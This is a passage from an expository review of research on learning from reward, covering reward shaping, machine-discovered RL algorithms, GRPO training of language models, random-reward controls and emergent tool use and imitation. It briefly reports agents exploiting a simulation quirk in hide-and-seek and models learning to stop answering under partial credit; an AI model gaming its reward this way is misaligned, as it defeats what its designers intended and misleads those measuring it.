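- Partial credit: a score between 0 and 1 for how many words overlap. If the reference is "Marie Skłodowska Curie", the answer "Marie Curie" earns 0.8.
- Partial credit with a floor: the same, but a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.

They then measured exact matches on more than 51,000 questions from seven tests. The untrained model got 9.2% right. After up to 180 training steps, the copies trained with the exact-match reward averaged 27.1%, those with partial credit 30.5%, and those with the floor 30.7%. The copies with the exact-match reward scored lowest for all three seeds, even though only that reward matched what the tests measured.

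Jayadas and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how the training works. The model makes five attempts at each question, and training scores each attempt by how it compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five

As in Schulman's analysis, the model learns nothing from a question if all five attempts get 0. Early in training, about 5% of attempts were exact matches. If every question were equally hard, all five attempts would fail 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, and the true share is probably higher because some questions are much harder than others. Partial credit can still give a near miss a higher reward than nonsense. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't record how often all five rewards were equal.

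The exact-match reward's lower score may not reflect a lower limit on what it can achieve. One copy's score rose from 24.9% at its best early checkpoint to 31.8% when training continued to about 310 steps, so the reward may only be slow to start working. The copies trained with it were also more capable than their scores suggest. On questions that needed several facts, they failed to finish 22.8% of their attempts, against 12.7% for copies trained with partial credit and 5.0% for those trained with the floor. Among finished attempts with two searches, they were slightly more accurate than the other copies.

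The experiment used only three seeds, and the researchers chose each copy's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they reported results. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would still come last for all three seeds one time in 27. The researchers also cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters that found the opposite, because models given partial credit learned to stop giving answers. All these models were pretrained on human text, so neither reading covers them, but the results show that a tester should try several reward shapes before blaming a failure on reward itself.

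A larger change is to split the reward among several learners. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that had to balance several bodily needs, much as an animal needs both food and water. They compared a standard agent, which learned from one overall measure of success, with a modular agent, which had a separate learner and reward for each need. The modular agents explored without needing added random actions, adapted better when the world changed, and coped better as the number of needs grew.

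This supports Vamplew's practical argument that separate rewards help an agent learn, although it doesn't show that a single reward could never produce the same abilities. The modular agents also had a different architecture, so a third agent could help separate the two effects. It would be a single network that receives one total reward for choosing actions but learns to predict each need separately. If it did as well as the modular agent, the benefit would come from the extra information rather than from having several decision-making modules.

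### Learning rules found by machine

In the experiments so far, people designed the rule that turns experience into learning. Oh, Hessel and colleagues asked whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). Oh, Farquhar and colleagues pursued the idea on a much larger scale in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). Silver and Singh, who helped propose the 2021 hypothesis, worked on both projects.

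The method has two loops. In the inner loop, many agents play many games, and a shared rule determines how each agent updates its policy and predictions. In the outer loop, the system adjusts the rule so that agents that learn with it collect more reward. One discovered rule, Disco57, beat the best human-designed rules on the Atari benchmark. Its average score, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, was 13.86, where a human scores 1. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games not used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, learned from a more varied set of environments and was stronger still.

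The transfer to new games is the more important result, because a rule that worked only on the games used to find it might just be tuned to them. The transfer suggests that a search guided by reward can produce a general learning algorithm and can determine what an agent should predict. In UNREAL and Dreamer, the designers chose what the agent predicts. If a rule found by such a search trained agents to predict their observations because doing so earned more reward, the prediction objective would itself be a product of reward.

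However, the rule comes from an outer search, so it counts as innate knowledge for each new agent. People also designed the learning method used in the outer search and chose the games.

The experiments provide no comparable evidence about architecture, because people also designed the agents' networks. Researchers could get such evidence by letting the outer loop choose the network's layout as well as the learning rule, then comparing the result with the best human design in unfamiliar worlds. They would have to count all the experience and computation the outer loop used, or the discovered agent would seem to need far less of both than it did.

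## What reward training adds to a language model

The largest experiments with reward now start from a language model that has already learned from human text. Although they fall outside both readings of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, they can show what reward adds to such a model and whether there is a limit to what it can add.

### Training with checkable answers

The usual method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best-known version, repeats these steps:

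1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, for example 16. Each contains some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. It ignores the reasoning.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group, using the formula from the previous section.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A cap on the size of each change helps to keep training stable.

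If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. Training provides no worked solutions, so it can only reinforce successes that the model already produces occasionally.

### Reading a scaling curve

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how scores grow with this kind of training. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of these problems for testing, and the model attempted each one 16 times every 100 training steps.

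The researchers first tested design choices one at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed each choice in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run took 100,000. They describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct attempts after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises.

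Suppose that a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint after 2,000 GPU-hours. With B = 1, it improves like this:

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Multiple of the midpoint | Share of the gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 18,000 | 9 | 90% | 56% |
| 198,000 | 99 | 99% | 59.6% |

With B = 2, the ceiling would be the same, but the model would make 90% of its gain by 6,000 GPU-hours instead of 18,000.

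Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to the first half of their longest run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off at about 65%. A power law, which is the usual formula for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve everything. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

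### What a ceiling limits

A fitted ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. In an early version of the recipe, computing the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Someone who had seen only the first version might have blamed the reward for a rounding problem. Larger batches of problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, though both slowed early training.

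A much larger model, Llama-4 Scout, had a far higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth as much reward training. The reward was the same, so something else about the smaller model must have lowered its ceiling. It could have been the network's capacity or what the model learned in pretraining, and this comparison can't separate the two.

Even if no change of recipe could raise the ceiling, that would not show a limit on learning from reward in general, because the model practised repeatedly on one collection of problems and was tested on problems from the same collection. Other problems might teach it other skills. Scores on different tests can also level off at different times. In runs with small batches, the score on the held-back problems kept rising after scores on outside tests had stalled. To argue that learning from reward has reached its limit,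 a tester would need to find the same ceiling across recipes, model sizes and sets of problems.

### Success in many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems.

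Suppose that a base model solves every problem 2% of the time. After reward training, it solves 60% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model overtakes it when each gets about 46 attempts per problem, and it solves almost every problem when given 256. Training has made the model reliable on some problems but left it unable to solve the rest, which it could solve before.

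Pass@k can also mislead, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Researchers therefore have to read the reasoning, or use tasks such as programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

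### Sharpening or creating

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues challenged the belief that reward training gives language models new reasoning abilities. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, which measures the share of problems a model solves within k attempts. They compared base models with reward-trained versions in maths, and made similar comparisons in programming and in questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the models without reward training caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version did.

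They concluded that reward training had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Researchers call this sharpening. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

Yue and colleagues read each model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. The base model had found at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the reward-trained model to 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

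Soon afterwards, ProRL (2025) reported the opposite. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current methods and recommended longer training as a possible remedy.

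In a later study, *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models, including a second version of ProRL, with the models they started from, and divided each change in score into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain from problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the loss from problems that the trained model finished eight times and always got wrong.

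Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts before training and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. If reach is zero, finishing accounts for 18 percentage points (0.3 × 0.6) of the 24-point gain, and reliability accounts for the other 6 (0.6 × 0.1).

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes Yang measured. At the token limit used to train ProRL's second version, finishing accounted for all of that model's gain on physics problems. When the starting models already had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a reward-trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these wins held up after more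 attempts or a reading of the solutions.

This is good evidence that a higher score doesn't have to mean new knowledge. But all 20 models were built on models that had already learned long reasoning, mostly by imitating stronger ones, which may have left less for them to discover through reward training. Yang's definition of reach is also narrow. If a model goes from solving a problem in one of eight attempts to solving it in all eight, the whole improvement counts as reliability, not reach.

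Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that sharpening comes from the imitation stage that often precedes reward training. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and saved copies along the way. Reward training a copy straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level maths. When they first trained the copy to imitate solutions to the same questions, reward training still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that a model explores less during reward training if it has already seen solutions.

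That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' maths tests included models that received rewards straight after pretraining, and these still fell behind their base models. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, whereas the base models in the earlier study sometimes needed hundreds to get ahead. Repeating Bansal and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 attempts per problem would show whether the two results really conflict.

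In chess, researchers can measure how reward training changes a model's preferences, because they can calculate the probability it gives to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured, which helps explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@16 stays flat.

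Whether reward training creates an ability depends on how often a model must already succeed before it counts as having that ability. A model that plays a move with a probability of 4% rarely plays it on any single attempt, but has a more than 99% chance of playing it at least once in 128 attempts. Researchers could avoid much of the argument by publishing the success rate on each problem before and after training, instead of calling an ability new or old.

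### Building long solutions from short steps

Sharpening an existing ability is even harder to distinguish from creating a new one when a problem takes several steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes all five steps of a problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it completes all five about 16.8% of the time. The model has only become better at steps it could already do, but it now sometimes solves problems that it almost never solved before.

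Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four unfamiliar algebraic systems, so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers. The models practised 12,800 single operations with rewards and were then tested on chains of two to five operations. Accuracy on the chains correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills also got worse, because training maximises the average reward and can make a model worse at one kind of problem while making it better at another.

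They regard a problem as beyond a model if the model fails it 128 times in a row, so they describe the improvement as a new capability. But by their own figures, a model with a 0.24% success rate on the five-step problem would have about a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. With enough attempts, the improvement would count as sharpening under the test that Yue and colleagues use.

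A harder test is whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it has practised only separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models usually scored above 69% on separate maths skills after reward training but mostly failed when a solution required two of them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) rewarded models for solving chains of three to five algebra problems. The models improved a great deal if they had first imitated solutions to two-part chains, but not at all if they had imitated only solutions to the separate parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier result by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reward could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

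Models learn to combine skills better when they practice on combined problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models received rewards for solving problems made by joining two others, then attempted three-part problems. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reward training, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than practice on those skills improves combined tasks.

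In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used rewards to train models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models handled more numbers than they had seen in training and found solutions with new structures. They learned shallow, balanced structures before deep, lopsided ones, and some of the lopsided ones remained difficult.

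These experiments suggest that reward can extend a way of combining skills, but only if the model already combines them successfully some of the time. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) fits this explanation. Its models gained most from reward when pretraining had included a few fairly hard problems. In that case, pass@128 on still harder problems rose by more than 22 points. The models gained little when pretraining had already covered those problems thoroughly.

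### Reward compared with demonstrations

A reward-trained model may also be better than its base model only because it has practised the task, which demonstrations could have achieved more cheaply. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a test in which a model diagnoses faults in computer training jobs, and a program gives partial credit for each correct part of the answer. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters in several ways and tested it on 200 hard tasks:

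| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Reward only | 0.325 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 |
| Demonstrations, then reward | 0.830 |

The gain between the first and last rows came almost entirely from the demonstrations, so comparing only those rows could overstate what reward added. After the demonstrations, the model's remaining mistakes were mostly systematic. On 95 of the 160 tasks it hadn't fully mastered, three separate attempts earned exactly the same score. Sagtani and Garg suggest that these uniform scores gave the model little to learn from during reward training.

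The experiment was small, with a single training run of 60 steps for each kind of reward training. The demonstrations were also perfect, because the program that generated the tasks supplied them. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations can be much more efficient than reward, but not that reward would have failed with more time.

Bansal and colleagues got a different result on school-level maths, where their model already solved some problems. After at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, training with reward alone gave a higher pass@1 than imitating one solution per problem, and did about as well as imitation followed by reward. With about 23 solutions per problem to imitate, imitation followed by reward gave the best pass@1, and imitation alone gave the best pass@8 and pass@32. Reward training straight after pretraining was less effective on harder competition problems. The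 value of demonstrations thus depends on how many there are and on how often the model succeeds without them.

### Random rewards as a control

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that some language models got better at maths even when training assigned rewards at random, regardless of whether the answers were correct. A gain over the base model therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned from being told which answers are correct. If a model gains 25 points with correct rewards and 20 with random ones, the information in the reward accounts for at most a small part of the gain.

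In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested correct and random rewards on OLMo-2, an open language model, at successive stages of its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test answers could not explain all of the gains. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards did very little. Later, correct rewards improved performance, but random ones still had little effect. Once the developers began training the model on a smaller selection of high-quality, task-focused text, random rewards could also produce large gains.

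Two versions of the model had the same initial accuracy of 3.5%, but when trained with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Models with the same score before reward training can therefore differ greatly in how much they improve with it.

The researchers then took two neighbouring versions, one from just before the task-focused text and one from 5 billion tokens into it, and trained both on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When both trained on the earlier version's attempts, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When both trained on the later version's attempts, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7. Since everything else was the same, any difference between the two must have come from what the later version had learned from text.

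In the best of 16 runs, random rewards raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80%. Picking out that run required the correct answers, which the rewards had not used, so the average gains are a fairer measure.

The instructions also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. They suggest that random rewards can accidentally reinforce useful habits from pretraining that the prompt has already brought out. Others attribute the gains to the way GRPO caps each change to the model, which may favour behaviour that pretraining has already made likely.

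Random rewards have weaker effects elsewhere. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded a small model for writing answers to which a second model assigned high probability. When the second model was an untrained network with random weights, judges preferred the small model's answers after reward training to the base model's answers 55.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With trained second models, the figure was always above 59% and reached about 70% with the best ones.

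Other controls change what the reward measures. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of one base model on 5,000 prompts each. A copy rewarded for correct maths answers rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on a standard maths test. Another copy, trained only on everyday chat with rewards from a model of human preferences, reached 79.2%. The preference model may score good reasoning highly, so its rewards weren't random, but the result shows that much of the gain in maths didn't depend on checking maths answers.

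*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which a short opening cue, such as "Alright", gave a base model much of the benefit of reward training without the training. An experiment should therefore compare training that rewards correct answers with a better prompt, random rewards, and rewards for format alone. Only a gain beyond what these alternatives produce is good evidence that the model learned from being right or wrong.

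### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the mathematics of 2026

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a language model that appeared to learn reasoning from reward. The "Zero" means that its developer, DeepSeek, gave the model no demonstrations of reasoning between pretraining and reward training. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes the model's training as using two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format, with no grade for the reasoning that led to the answer. The model nevertheless began to check its work and reflect on its mistakes.

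This is strong evidence that people don't have to demonstrate long reasoning to a pretrained model, but much weaker evidence that reasoning can come from reward alone. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites studies that found that base models already check their work and backtrack, and one that found that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reward training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. People who stress human data and people who stress reward could both have expected the result.

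In 2026, language models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. No text could have contained those proofs, so the models did more than recall what people had written. The proofs count heavily against the idea that a model trained on human text can't go beyond human knowledge. They also weaken Silver and Sutton's claim that AI lost the ability to discover new knowledge when it turned to human data.

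A language model that proves a new theorem after reward training may only have become more reliable at steps it could already take, so the proof doesn't show that reward created the ability. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed 13% of the time. Nobody would ever have seen the base model complete the proof, and for mathematicians this would plainly be a new ability, even if the base model could already take every step.

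Proof checkers also make it useful to generate many attempts. A person who gets 1,000 answers from a model may not know which to trust, but a checker can pick out the one valid proof. Some discoveries may therefore result as much from the number of attempts as from training. To measure what reward contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems, checker and amount of compute. Even if the base model failed completely, the comparison would not show whether a model could find the proofs without being trained on human mathematics.

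### The missing experiment

Most of these studies fix the base model and vary the reward training. To find out how much the results depend on human data, researchers also need studies that fix the reward training and vary the pretraining, including versions with no human data.

Shen and colleagues have come closest. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on different amounts of human play, then gave some of them the same kind of reward training. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after reward training, with a rank correlation of 0.99 when the amount of reward training was large and fixed. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reward-training compute. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical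 text.

Bansal and colleagues also varied the content of pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reward training raised accuracy on school-level maths from about 2% to 18%. This figure excludes some early runs that failed. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning increased the later gains from reward training much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

Both studies show that human data makes reward training more productive. But neither shows what reward training would do without human data, because every model had learned from some human games or text. Most of the chess runs also stopped while scores were still rising, so they are better evidence of how fast models improve than of how high their scores can go. Only the runs with 20 million parameters were long enough to estimate a maximum score, and in those runs better pretraining went with a higher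 maximum.

A full version of the experiment could use chess models with the same architecture and four kinds of pretraining:

| Pretraining | What the model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Random legal games | The rules |
| Games by weak human players | The rules and some strategy |
| Games by strong human players | The rules and good strategy |

Every model would then receive the same puzzles, rewards and number of attempts. Some puzzles would have to be very easy, or the weakest models might never earn a reward. The researchers would also have to skip the stage in which Shen and colleagues trained their models on puzzle solutions. They would continue training until every model had stopped improving, then repeat the comparison with equal total compute for each model, including pretraining.

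If all four models reached the same final level of play, human games would only have saved time. If the models pretrained on human games were still ahead after all four stopped improving, and kept their lead with larger networks and better training methods, human data would have supplied something that reward could not. AlphaZero makes the first outcome plausible for chess, although it had the rules and a search procedure built in.

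The result would be more informative in mathematics, where no system trained from scratch has had comparable success. Researchers could pretrain one model on human mathematical writing and another on formal proofs that a program had generated at random from axioms, then train both with rewards from the same proof checker. The second model's pretraining data would reflect the rules of proof, but not which theorems people find interesting or how they usually prove them. If that model eventually proved hard theorems as often as the first, it would be the best evidence so far that reward can replace what language models now learn from people.

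## Whether language, imitation and social skill appear without being trained for

Silver and colleagues predict that agents can learn language and imitation from reward, because both abilities are useful. An agent that understands a warning avoids harm, one that can say "fetch" may get a dog to bring something nearer, and one that watches others can learn what they know. Language models can't show whether language arises from reward, because they are first trained on human text. But each prediction concerns a single ability, so researchers can test it in a small environment with agents that have seen no human data.

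### Testing one ability at a time

The world should make the ability useful but not compulsory. Liu, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain why: if an agent can't solve a task without language, the designer has prescribed language, and it no longer counts as a by-product. A good test has five steps:

1. Estimate the ability's premium, which is how much more reward an agent can earn with the ability than without it. A hand-written agent, or one trained with extra signals, can supply the estimate.
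2. Reward only the outcome, such as food eaten or games won.
3. Check that the agent really uses the ability by changing the information it relies on. An agent that reads signs should go to the wrong place if the sign is wrong.
4. Test the agent in situations it hasn't met before.
5. Change the reward and train again.

Testers often skip the first step, which is to measure how much extra reward an ability such as language would earn the agent. If it would earn almost none, an agent that maximises reward has no reason to acquire the ability, and its absence is not evidence against the hypothesis that scalar reward suffices.

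### Tools in hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment of this kind is a game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and as many seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could drag objects and lock them in place. Hiders earned +1 while they were all out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game. Nobody earned anything for touching an object, but the agents learned to use them:

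| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers climb into the forts with ramps | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps away and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the forts | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

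Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. In the fifth, agents exploit a quirk of the simulation that lets them push themselves along while standing on a box and gripping it.

This is strong evidence that a simple reward can produce tool use, but it took 380 million games. At five minutes each, played back to back, they would take about 3,600 years. The agents also needed a lot of data in each training update. They reached the fourth stage with updates of 32,000 or 64,000 short chunks of experience, but runs with 8,000 or 16,000 never converged. Someone who had tried only the smaller updates might have concluded that reward can't produce tool use.

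During training, each agent's value function received information about the whole world, including everything hidden from the agent. Under the counting rule, this information is an extra signal. When Baker and colleagues limited the value function to what the agent could see, the agents got no further than using ramps with the same computing budget. On the strict reading, therefore, only forts and ramps count so far, not the later stages.

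The experiment also shows how much the agents' behavior depends on their world. With the same reward and learning algorithm, removing the walls reduced the six stages to four with mixed team sizes and to two with one hider and one seeker. In the two-stage worlds, hiders ran away, and in some they carried boxes as shields.

The evidence of social skill is weaker. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes during preparation than a single hider did. That suggests some division of labour, but three hiders can also do more than one without coordinating. Nothing in the six stages requires an agent to work out what another agent knows. A better test would adapt the 2021 paper's example of a squirrel that bluffs about where its nuts are. Rivals would steal stored food only if they had seen the agent store it, and the agent would be rewarded only for eating. The tester could then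 block a rival's view with an unfamiliar kind of screen and see whether the agent took fewer precautions.

The skills also transferred poorly. Baker and colleagues gave agents trained on hide-and-seek five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had practised exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, despite having built forts in millions of games. On the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as those from the sixth. The agents had learned to use tools in one game, but this fell short of a general understanding of tools.

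### Learning by watching an expert

Silver and colleagues expect imitation to arise when an agent treats other agents as part of its environment. Researchers usually train a machine to imitate by giving it a record of an expert's actions. A child watching its mother has no such record, and has to work out how her movements relate to its own.

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether reward is enough for social learning. Their agents moved around a grid with three identical goals, which they had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. An agent received +1 for the first goal it visited and for each later goal it visited in the right order, and −1.5 for a goal visited out of order. Two experts trained by reinforcement learning shared the grid. The experts gradually changed colour as they earned reward, so a learner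 could see which agents were doing well.

Agents that trained alone all settled for visiting one goal and stopping, for a total of 1. Plain reward learners that could watch the experts did exactly the same. The researchers then added a prediction loss:

J = average over steps of |next observation − predicted next observation|

To predict the next image well, the network has to anticipate what the experts will do. Most of the agents trained this way outscored the experts. They waited while an expert found the right order and incurred the penalties for its mistakes, then followed that expert. They also followed new experts through mazes they had never seen. But some agents failed completely, and the prediction loss didn't help agents that trained alone.

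Ndousse and colleagues start their explanation with an agent that has never earned a reward. It may watch an expert unlock a door but, as in Schulman's analysis, it learns nothing while its return is zero. This is correct, but it doesn't quite fit their own experiment, where every agent could earn a reward of 1 from the first goal. A likelier problem there is that an agent learns to stop after one goal, so it never follows an expert to the second and never discovers that following earns more reward.

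Both the failure and the success fit the permissive reading. The experts were artificial, and the added loss only trained the agent to predict its own observations. The result counts against the strict reading, but only at a small scale, because the networks had about 670,000 parameters and were trained mainly on a desktop computer.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the task into a 3D world with hills and obstacles, and asked whether an agent could remember what it had seen after the expert left. Their measure compares the agent's score alone (A_solo) with its scores when an expert is present throughout (A_full) or only for the first half (A_half), where E is the expert's score:

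CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Suppose the expert scores 10 and the agent scores 0 on its own. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets at once scores 10 and then 5, so CT = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. One that follows perfectly and remembers scores 10 both times, so CT = 1. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT of 0.

In ablations, the agents scored nothing without any one of a memory, an expert to watch or an "attention loss". If the expert never disappeared during training, they learned to follow it but not to remember. In complex worlds they also needed a curriculum that made the tasks harder as they improved.

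Bhoopchand and colleagues also checked that the agents were copying. Every task had two equally good solutions, the correct order and its reverse, and the expert demonstrated only one. In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit the agent made went in the direction it had been shown. It also copied an expert that demonstrated a wrong order, and continued to do so after the expert had gone. Silver and colleagues expect a good observer to avoid bad examples, but these agents had trained only with near-perfect experts, so they had no reason to learn to do this.

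According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, an agent can learn this skill from individual reward alone, given skilled companions and a few minimal biases. But the result depends heavily on one of those biases, the attention loss, which trained the network to predict the other player's position as measured by a sensor the network couldn't read. The designers chose that target because they knew the other player mattered, so the loss is an extra signal that even the permissive reading doesn't cover. The skilled companions were also hand-written programs that knew the correct order in advance. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that a stronger algorithm or a simpler world might make the attention loss unnecessary, and note that human infants have a similar bias from a very young age.

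Agents can learn from the previous generation of agents instead of from hand-written experts. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, 2024) reports that reward learners accumulate skills over generations if training balances learning from others with learning alone.

Copying doesn't necessarily involve understanding other minds, so a test of imitation is not a test of social understanding. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulates agents that respond to simple cues from an expert without inferring what the expert believes or wants, and then tests them with the expert gone.

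### When copying isn't worth it

Some worlds give an agent no reason to copy. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work by Bhoopchand and colleagues, proves this for an extreme case. If an agent can see everything that affects its reward, keeps a separate entry for every possible situation, and earns rewards that don't depend on the expert, then watching the expert gives it no new information, and reward can't teach it to copy. For reward to teach copying, something must be hidden from the agent, or the world must be too large for it to treat every situation separately.

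Agents also rely on copying only when trial and error would lose them more reward. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for visiting a wrong goal, their agents learned to find the order themselves and didn't come to rely on the experts. In the 3D world, agents trained only on small, flat maps copied for a while, then learned to find the order by experiment, so their scores kept rising while CT fell back towards 0. Agents that had never had an expert to watch didn't learn to experiment in this way.

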